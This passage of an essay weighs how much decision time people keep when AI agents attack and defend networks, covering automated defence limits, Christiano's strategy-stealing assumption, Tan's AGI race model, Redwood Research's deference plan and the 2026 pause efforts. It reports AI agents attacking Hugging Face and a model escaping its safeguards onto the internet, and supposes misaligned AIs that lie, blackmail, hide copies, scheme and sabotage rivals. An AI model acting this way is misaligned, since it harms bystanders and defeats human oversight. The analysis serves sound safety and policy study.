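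*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) offers direct evidence that automated defence can add time. Across the simulated networks, AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders and 0–55% of the time with AI defenders. On a simulated company network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 tripled the time attackers needed and reduced the number of computers they took over by 45%. If the hospital's L tripled from 60 minutes to 180, W would rise from 40 minutes to 160, well above the hour that people need. But the tripling comes from one scenario, and the results depended heavily on how well the defenders could monitor the network.

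Software can also enforce these limits strictly. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a system that carries out an agent's request only if the action is on an approved list and the report has the right form. In 18 trials against a simulated attack, the agents contained the attack with a valid block 13 times. The software rejected four reports for their form, and in one trial the agent chose to do nothing. Rejecting a malformed request is safer than guessing what it means, but it leaves the attack unblocked.

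Faster responses may be less accurate. *OpenSec* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to incidents with misleading evidence. On average, GPT-5.2 began containment after investigating 27% of an episode, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and had the lowest false-positive rate. *OpenSec* tested only a few models, so the difference in false positives may be due more to other differences between the models than to how long they waited.

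Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) modelled a security team that reviews either 12% of its AI alerts or all of them. Full review cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection fell from 97.1% to 88.5% because the simulated analyst missed one real attack in ten. The inputs are illustrative, but the results suggest a reason to require stronger evidence for ending a hold than for starting one, since a tired reviewer might otherwise let a real intruder back in.

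None of these trials can show which side is faster. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, finds that no common measure of offensive and defensive tempo exists. Hugging Face saved days of analysis, for example, but that can't be compared with the intruder's 22 seconds per action. *CWE-bench* (2026) also notes that a working break-in proves that an attack succeeded, while a quiet network may mean that the defence worked, that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed the attack.

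Matching the attacker's speed might not give people more time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue. If attackers alone become four times faster, the rate of successful attacks rises from 2.06 to 13.23 per unit of time. If defenders speed up equally, the main effect is that the same events happen faster. People still need an hour to deliberate, so they fall further behind unless the defence delays the harm.

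### Whether this is delegation under another name

A machine that disconnects a hospital department has made a decision, even if someone approved the rule it followed months earlier. That person didn't know which patients would be in the building, so critics can reasonably call this delegation.

Envelopes tend to widen because, after an attack gets through, adding one more permitted action looks sensible and nobody wants to answer for having refused it. Ghanem recommends handling more work by widening envelopes instead of giving each approval less attention, with a named person responsible for every change. Companies that sell automated defence also push for wider envelopes. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) declares that "static, human-paced security is finished" and cites the 2025 matches as evidence that defending agents out-patch attackers, a claim that holds only for the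 loosest standard. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents, although the paper calls for a partnership between people and AI, not full automation.

A reversible act can also provoke an irreversible reply. Suppose a military system detects an intrusion and jams a rival's satellite link for ten minutes. The link recovers fully, but while it is down the rival can't tell whether the jamming is a defensive hold or the start of an attack. If the rival's estimate of the chance of attack jumps from 10% to 50%, it passes the 40% threshold in the earlier first-strike example, and the rival may fire before the link comes back.

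The Hugging Face case shows how easily an automatic counterattack could hit the wrong party. On 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, the company still didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI publicly said on 21 July that its own models were. The agents had also worked through accounts and services belonging to others, so a counterattack could have damaged bystanders. Schneier thought that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis.

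Defenders of the envelope can accept that it delegates something and still argue that the main decision stays with people. After the billing office goes offline, people decide whether to close the hospital, rebuild its systems or accuse anyone, and the hold gives them more time to decide. Boboila and colleagues give a technical example. When an intruder steals the password of a network's main administrator account, no automated system can safely reset the password, because other programs store it in places nobody can reliably list. The system can block some uses of the account, but a person has to work out the repair.

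This argument works when the hold leaves people with enough time and the same important choices they had before it. That is true for a billing office but not for the jammed satellite link, where the rival may remove the option of peace within minutes. An envelope should therefore cover only equipment that its owner controls, and leave out any whose sudden silence could frighten a rival. That excludes much of what a military might want to automate.

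The pressure to widen the limits is harder to deal with, because recording who approved a change doesn't prevent it. One safeguard would be to ban widening them during an incident and make every new permission expire after, say, 90 days. To renew a permission, someone would then have to argue for it again after the fear had passed.

### Signs that an envelope is failing

Ghanem argues that one sign that operators aren't really reviewing a machine's decisions is that they never overrule it, even though tests show it makes errors. If 5% of the machine's holds are wrong, careful reviewers should reverse about ten out of 200, and the chance that all 200 were correct is less than 1 in 25,000. Managers can also plant false alarms and count how many the reviewers catch.

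Another problem is that holds run out before anyone makes a decision. If that happens in 30 cases out of 100, the default has decided those 30, and the envelope has become the kind of delegation it was meant to avoid. The hospital would then need more people on call, or longer holds where patients can tolerate them. Restoration drills that take 20 minutes when the envelope allows 2 are just as serious, because the action is less reversible than the person who approved it believed.

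The history of changes to the envelope can reveal a gradual loss of human control. If a hospital has widened its envelope eight times in a year and never narrowed it, managers should check whether the machine now takes actions that the original signatories reserved for people.

Recent mistakes deserve attention because they may come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026, *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*) studied records of AI agents at work and found that earlier errors helped predict later ones. The analysis is exploratory, and one of its two datasets had only 52 errors in the sessions used for testing. If defence agents behave similarly, a wrong disconnection is a reason to narrow the agent's limits until someone has found the cause. Withdrawing every permission would be risky during an attack, because an intruder could then disable the defence by tricking it into one mistake.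 A hospital, for example, could still let the agent disconnect the billing office but require a doctor's approval for anything that affects patients.

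## Whether the tempo can be lowered when a rival will not slow down

A hospital can disconnect its billing office without the intruder's consent, but a pause that binds both sides requires the rival to agree to it and keep to it. If the rival refuses to slow down, people have to rely on what they can do alone, at least until it changes its mind.

### What one side can do alone

A country can take most of the measures that lengthen a decision window without its rival's consent. It can harden its grid, use an adaptation buffer, improve its warning systems and let machines take holding actions on its own equipment. It can also pause its own AI development, though a rival that carries on may then take the lead. Inspections, hotlines and agreed pauses require the rival's cooperation.

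The importance of a rival's refusal to slow down depends on the kind of rival. A state or company may refuse today and accept next year if the terms improve. A misaligned AI might promise anything, and nobody could hold it to the promise once it had hidden copies of itself. Speed is not a goal of automated systems that escalate by accident, so their owners may be glad to slow them down once they notice.

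| Measure | Needs consent? | State or company that can bargain | Misaligned AI | Systems escalating by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | No | Works, but may alarm the rival if it also blunts retaliation | Works while it keeps pace with the AI | Works, because damage spreads more slowly |
| Adaptation buffer | No | Lasts until the rival builds or copies the capability | No help if the AI's own developer has the capability first | Gives time to test how systems interact |
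| Earlier warning | No, except for inspections | Works best on large construction projects | Weak, because the AI may hide the signs | Works well, because nobody is hiding anything |
| Automated holds on one's own equipment | No | Work if they don't frighten the rival | Work if the AI can't edit the limits | Work well |
| One-sided pause in AI development | No | May cost the lead | Delays building such an AI at home | Delays the use of untested systems |
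| Agreed pause or pacing | Yes | Possible if each side can check the other | Can't bind the AI, but can bind people who might build one | Works if the owners agree |
| Hotline | Yes | Works if someone answers | Helps governments work out who is attacking | Works well |

Agreements are therefore useful against a misaligned AI mainly before it exists. Once it is acting on its own, only measures that don't need its consent remain. Accidents are the easiest case, because if two programs are reacting to each other, stopping either one breaks the loop, as the five-second halt did in the flash crash. An owner might still hesitate to stop first if doing so seemed to leave it exposed.

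### When the rival becomes four times faster

Dividing the hypothetical power grid into sections gave its operators 180 minutes. Delays took up 30 of those, leaving a decision window of 150 minutes, of which the operators needed 60.

Suppose the intruder uses an AI that gets through each section four times as fast. This cuts the 180 minutes to 45 and the decision window from 150 minutes to 15. By the response-time formula used for the original grid, the chance that people don't decide in time rises from about 3% to over 99%. If the grid company bought an AI that removed all of its own delays, the window would be 45 minutes, and people would still run out of time in about 72% of cases.

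To get the full hour back with the existing delays, the company needs barriers that would have held the original intruder for 360 minutes, twice as long as before. It would need 720 minutes' worth to restore the original window. If the rival's speed keeps doubling, a network that nobody improves soon stops giving people any time at all:

| Rival's speed | L (min) | Decision window (min) |
|---|---|---|
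| Original | 180 | 150 |
| Twice as fast | 90 | 60 |
| Four times | 45 | 15 |
| Eight times | 22.5 | −7.5 |

Protection therefore has to improve as fast as the rival does. Doubling the number of sections every time would keep L at 180 minutes, but a network with eight times as many sections would be expensive to run and hard to monitor. AI can reduce the cost by designing and testing the barriers, so a defender with comparable AI has some chance of keeping up, but only if it keeps hardening the network instead of treating that as a single project.

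Some delays stay the same however fast the intruder works. A transformer takes time to overheat, and a switch without a network connection can't be flipped until someone walks over to it. If 60 of the 180 minutes came from delays like these, an intruder four times as fast would still need 90 minutes, which leaves people exactly the hour they need. If the fixed delays came to 90 minutes, people would have that hour however fast the intruder became.

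Amdahl's law works in the defender's favour here because faster computation does not shorten a physical delay, so it makes sense for the grid company to spend on physical delays first. These delays still need checking, because an intruder might find a way around the switch or trick an employee into closing it.

### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

The grid example assumes that defenders are always responding to someone else's moves. A more optimistic view is that people with trustworthy AI can do whatever a hostile AI can do, and so don't have to fall behind. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers what would follow if this were true. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means copying it.

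The assumption concerns "flexible influence", meaning things like money, computing power and security that are useful for almost any goal. It holds that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that gains them about as much. So if people and their aligned AIs start with 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI starts with 1%, people should end up with roughly 99% of the influence.

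People wouldn't have to settle what they want during the contest with a rival. Their AI could build factories, keep them safe and preserve their options at machine speed. They could decide later how to use what it had gained, even if the decision window for each move were only a second long.

Christiano discusses many ways the assumption could fail, and four of them bear directly on time.

An AI can survive a plague or a ruined atmosphere that would kill people, so people have to spend effort on staying alive that the AI can put into winning. Postponing a decision helps people only if they survive long enough to make it.

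A hostile AI might surround people with misleading arguments to change what they want before they choose, and longer deliberation gives it more opportunities to do so. Cutting people off from the arguments would protect them but also make their deliberation worse.

Recklessness can be an advantage, because an AI that doesn't mind a 20% chance of wrecking the planet can make threats, with deadlines, that people can't sensibly copy.

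People may waste their 99% through poor coordination. Many copies of one AI might act as a single group, whereas governments with aligned AIs may fight one another or take months to agree.

In a comment on his essay, Christiano added that people might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Automated defence could go wrong this way if a company kept widening the range of actions the machine was allowed to take until it held most of the authority.

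Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a deeper objection. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand a subtle strategy. People can't copy a strategy they don't understand well enough to approve, so an AI that stays under human control might lose to one that doesn't. Wei Dai also pointed out that even if the assumption is true, people might not get what they want if it matters who acts first.

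Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to approve the strategy. A user could ask the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and to keep the user in control, instead of telling it to start a car company. He expects developers to train such an AI on the judgements of a still more capable one, so it would know as much as its unaligned competitors about which resources are useful. When he says the AI follows the user's preferences, he means those the user would have after careful reflection.

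The reply addresses the lack of speed, but it changes what control means. Another commenter, Issa Rice, noted that people who had reflected for a long time would disagree with their present selves about many things, so an AI that follows the preferences its user would have after reflection may leave the present user unhappy. During the contest, people might see their AI buying land or making alliances for reasons they couldn't follow. They would have to trust that the influence would still be theirs afterward.

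The optimistic case thus assumes that making an AI trustworthy slows it only a little, that people start with most of the resources, and that they can take back control later. With a large enough head start in resources, people could still win even if making an AI trustworthy halved its speed, but a larger head start wouldn't help if they couldn't take back control.

### Byrnes's doubts about good AI as a defence

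Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, questions whether a head start is enough. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he supposes that careful developers build a well-behaved general AI first, and asks whether it could protect everyone from a dangerous one that someone else builds later.

He thinks it might well fail. Destruction may be much easier than protection, since one engineered disease can threaten people everywhere while a defence has to reach all of them. An out-of-control AI could also steal computing power, lie and blackmail, while a well-behaved one has to obey the law and wait for permission, and its owners may not trust it with much power. The measures most likely to work, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI, might be ones few governments would approve in time.

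Careful developers also can't eliminate the risk from careless ones. Suppose 1,000 groups could each build a dangerous AI, and each had a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one did so within a year would be about 63%, and defenders would have to succeed every time it happened.

Byrnes's argument requires an out-of-control AI to gather enough resources to do great harm before anyone stops it. That is less likely if defenders own most of the computing power and have hardened the obvious targets. Hugging Face, for example, used its own AI to help contain intruding agents, though those intruders weren't trying to survive.

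His point about institutions has better support. The PHP patch took 71 days even though its developers had access to some of the world's best AI. An attacker's AI shortens L immediately, while much of the defender's delay comes from H and from carrying out decisions, where AI helps least.

### Tan's model of a race that danger doesn't stop

Byrnes worries that somebody will carelessly release a dangerous AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the financial economist David Tan (2026), explains why careful people might release one on purpose. It models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), where the winner takes nearly everything but both countries suffer equally if the AI turns out to be misaligned.

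Let V be the value of a safe AGI to the country that deploys it, I the cost of building it, and D the damage that a misaligned one would do to each country. The chance that it is safe is π. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two countries can expect:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". It creates what he calls a "suicide region", in which a country deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more if the rival goes first.

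In an invented example, V is 50, I is 1, D is 100 and π is 50%. The leader can expect −26 and the follower −50, so each country would rather lead. A country without a competitor would take the risk only if V were at least 102, and a planner who counted the damage to both countries would require at least 202. Under competition, a country would take the risk for any V above 2.

Waiting would make the AI safer. Tan assumes the chance that it is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast the research raises that chance. If two years of research give a 50% chance of safety, four years give 75%. The leader's expected result in the example would then rise from −26 to +11.5. But a country can't count on the two extra years unless its rival waits too.

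This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. If the rival might hold back, the choice becomes much like the decision about a first strike. Suppose both countries get 0 if neither deploys. A country that waits then loses 50 only if the rival deploys, so waiting is better whenever the chance of that is below 52%.

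| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result for the leader | −26 | −476 |
| Expected result for the follower | −50 | −500 |
| Result if neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting is better if the rival's chance of deploying is below | 52% | about 95% |

If the catastrophe would be larger, a country should wait even when it thinks the rival will probably deploy. The danger has no effect on the choice only if the rival is certain to deploy. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. That model applies before a race begins, while Tan's applies once it has begun. The two models differ mostly in what they assume about the rival's intentions, and evidence could change that assumption.

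Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the US should avoid provoking it. If they are right, a country that speeds up because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so.

A country has more reason to go first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Tan shows that the extra gain from going first is D × (own π − rival's π), where D is the harm from a catastrophe and π is the chance of safety. If the country puts its own chance of safety at 60% and the rival's at 50%, the extra gain is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore have the most reason to hurry. Tan gives the example of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued that a company at the frontier has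 more influence over safety standards.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them, not to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he accepts that setting an example works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He suggests requiring a developer to post a large sum before deployment, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, the sum would have to be 200, which is four times the prize and twice the cost of a catastrophe. He acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

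His other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the winner would have to guarantee the follower about 49.5% of it, and rival governments may find such a promise hard to believe. Checking on the rival's progress helps early in the race, when it can show that nobody is close to deploying. Near the end, checking could speed up the race, because a country that sees it is about to lose may deploy whatever it has.

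### Handing the work to AIs that people trust

If people can neither agree on a pause nor keep up on their own, they might let their own AI compete for them. Redwood Research, a US nonprofit that works on managing AI systems that may not be trustworthy, examines how to do this less dangerously in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* The paper defines full deference as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions.

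Redwood Research thinks fully deferring to AIs is probably the best strategy left if nobody can get more time for safety work. It says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that having more time would be "highly preferable". It would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable ones are harder to check and more likely to be plotting against their users.

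The plan relies on the first trusted AIs being good enough to make their successors more trustworthy and wiser, and on those successors doing the same for theirs. This takes work that a reckless competitor can skip, so the trusted AIs need a lead. Redwood Research guesses that, with a good start and a lead of about a month, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

Redwood Research suggests that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast, which would fit two and a half years of work into a month. The 90% figure is a judgement without data behind it, and it assumes that the handover goes well. Most of the essay also assumes that the first AIs are not scheming. If they are, a longer lead could give them more time to prepare.

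The trusted AIs could also extend their lead. Redwood Research mentions reaching agreements with foreign rivals, sabotaging them, arguing for new policies and sharing safety methods so that other developers act more sensibly. This would be using AI to lengthen the window, as Forethought recommends, but the AIs would choose the means and use much of the window themselves.

Redwood Research wants people to keep control of long-run questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, and wants the AIs to remain correctable by some group of people. In principle, this leaves the most important decisions to people, but earlier choices can settle them. If an AI sabotages a foreign data centre and starts a war, nobody will get to deliberate calmly afterwards about how to govern the Earth.

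But people don't have to give up every urgent decision. If they insist on approving five major acts in a month, such as an act of sabotage or a treaty, and each approval takes an hour, the AIs would wait for 5 hours out of 720, less than 1% of the month. Approving 1,000 acts one after another would take more hours than the month has. People could therefore reserve a short list of decisions for themselves even at a very high tempo, although an AI that runs 30 times as fast would experience each hour's wait as more than a day.

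An hour is enough only if people can understand the choice. The AIs would describe the situation, list the options and predict the results, and a small change in any of these could change what people choose. People would need a separate source of advice, perhaps a different company's model and some experts who had followed the work from the start. Without it, they would still have the right to approve the decision but would lose most of their influence over it.

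People would also have to decide in advance what the trusted AIs should do with any time gained. Redwood Research mentions a pause of several decades in which people work on alignment themselves, but expects it to be harder to reach. They could still instruct the AIs to aim for such a pause. Without that instruction, the AIs might use each extra month to build a successor, and deliberation would never catch up.

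### The attempt to slow down in 2026

Two of the companies in the race asked for a way to slow it in June 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight. Within days, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development so that safety work and society could keep up, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.

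On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

The statement says that society may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

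Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributes the large number of signatures to the letter's limited request, which people could support whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. He quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

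Nate Soares of MIRI thought it played down the danger. More time helps only if people have something useful to do with it, and Mowshowitz quotes Soares asking what use "security measures" would be against an AI that keeps improving itself.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejecting a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. This is the reasoning in Tan's model, with the rival's acceleration taken as certain. Bessent was predicting what China would do and did not say that it had turned down an offer.

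*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, set out a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The last step was to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

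Washington didn't follow. Three days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China and called for more coordination between major economies.

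State media is a poor guide to what a government would accept in private, but the complaint points to a real difficulty in the American proposals. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could see that as an offer in which both countries slow down but only the United States gets the chips.

On 29 September President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"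 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is one of the few measures on which the two governments made progress, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got past its safeguards and onto the internet. On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. The same day, OpenAI's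 leaders proposed adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

These delays count against the claim that no company can risk slowing down alone. They also count somewhat against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since OpenAI's first pause followed one. But the delays were short or partial, and each company could end its own at any time.

The companies may not firmly support binding rules. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still oppose a rule it thinks is badly written. But without outside checks, its competitors would have to take its word that it had slowed down.

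### How much time a slower pace would gain

Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much difference such delays would make. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model of how AI speeds up its own development. The figures are medians from very wide ranges. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

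| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Delaying the main training of one model by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the gain. A likely reason for the small gain is that staff and chips can do other useful research in the meantime. The waiting period gains more time because it repeatedly interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next.

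Whether two months is enough depends on how long people need to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could reduce it greatly. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how advanced AI might go wrong, but they can learn plenty from current models. Lifland and his colleagues believe making the risk very small would take many years.

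On either estimate, one country can't gain enough time by using up its lead in models. Open Chinese models have recently been 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If the US spent six months of a seven-month lead on safety, it would still be at least half a year short of what Amodei hopes for. Lifland concludes that agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race whatever the terms, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would have to wait for its benefits.

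The American lead may be larger than the gap between models suggests. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) puts the US advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers, so the country with more chips can run more experiments and put more AI workers into its economy. Parrack argues that the US could therefore slow down with little or no overall loss of speed.

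If the US used two-thirds of its computing power for safety research and ordinary services, the third left for making models more capable would still be three times China's total. The advantage would be smaller if China pooled its chips while American companies competed. If four American companies split the US total equally, each would have a little over twice China's total before setting anything aside for safety.

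Parrack considers the chance that China pools its computing power, that export controls fail, or that the US loses its lead by accident. A better training method could also make chips matter less, as DeepSeek's R1 did to some extent. A rival that stole a finished model would avoid much of the computing needed to train one. These risks give the US a reason to slow down in steps and check its lead at each step.

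A lead in computing power gives people time only against a rival that has fewer chips. It offers much less protection from a misaligned model inside an American company, because the model would already be running on that company's hardware.
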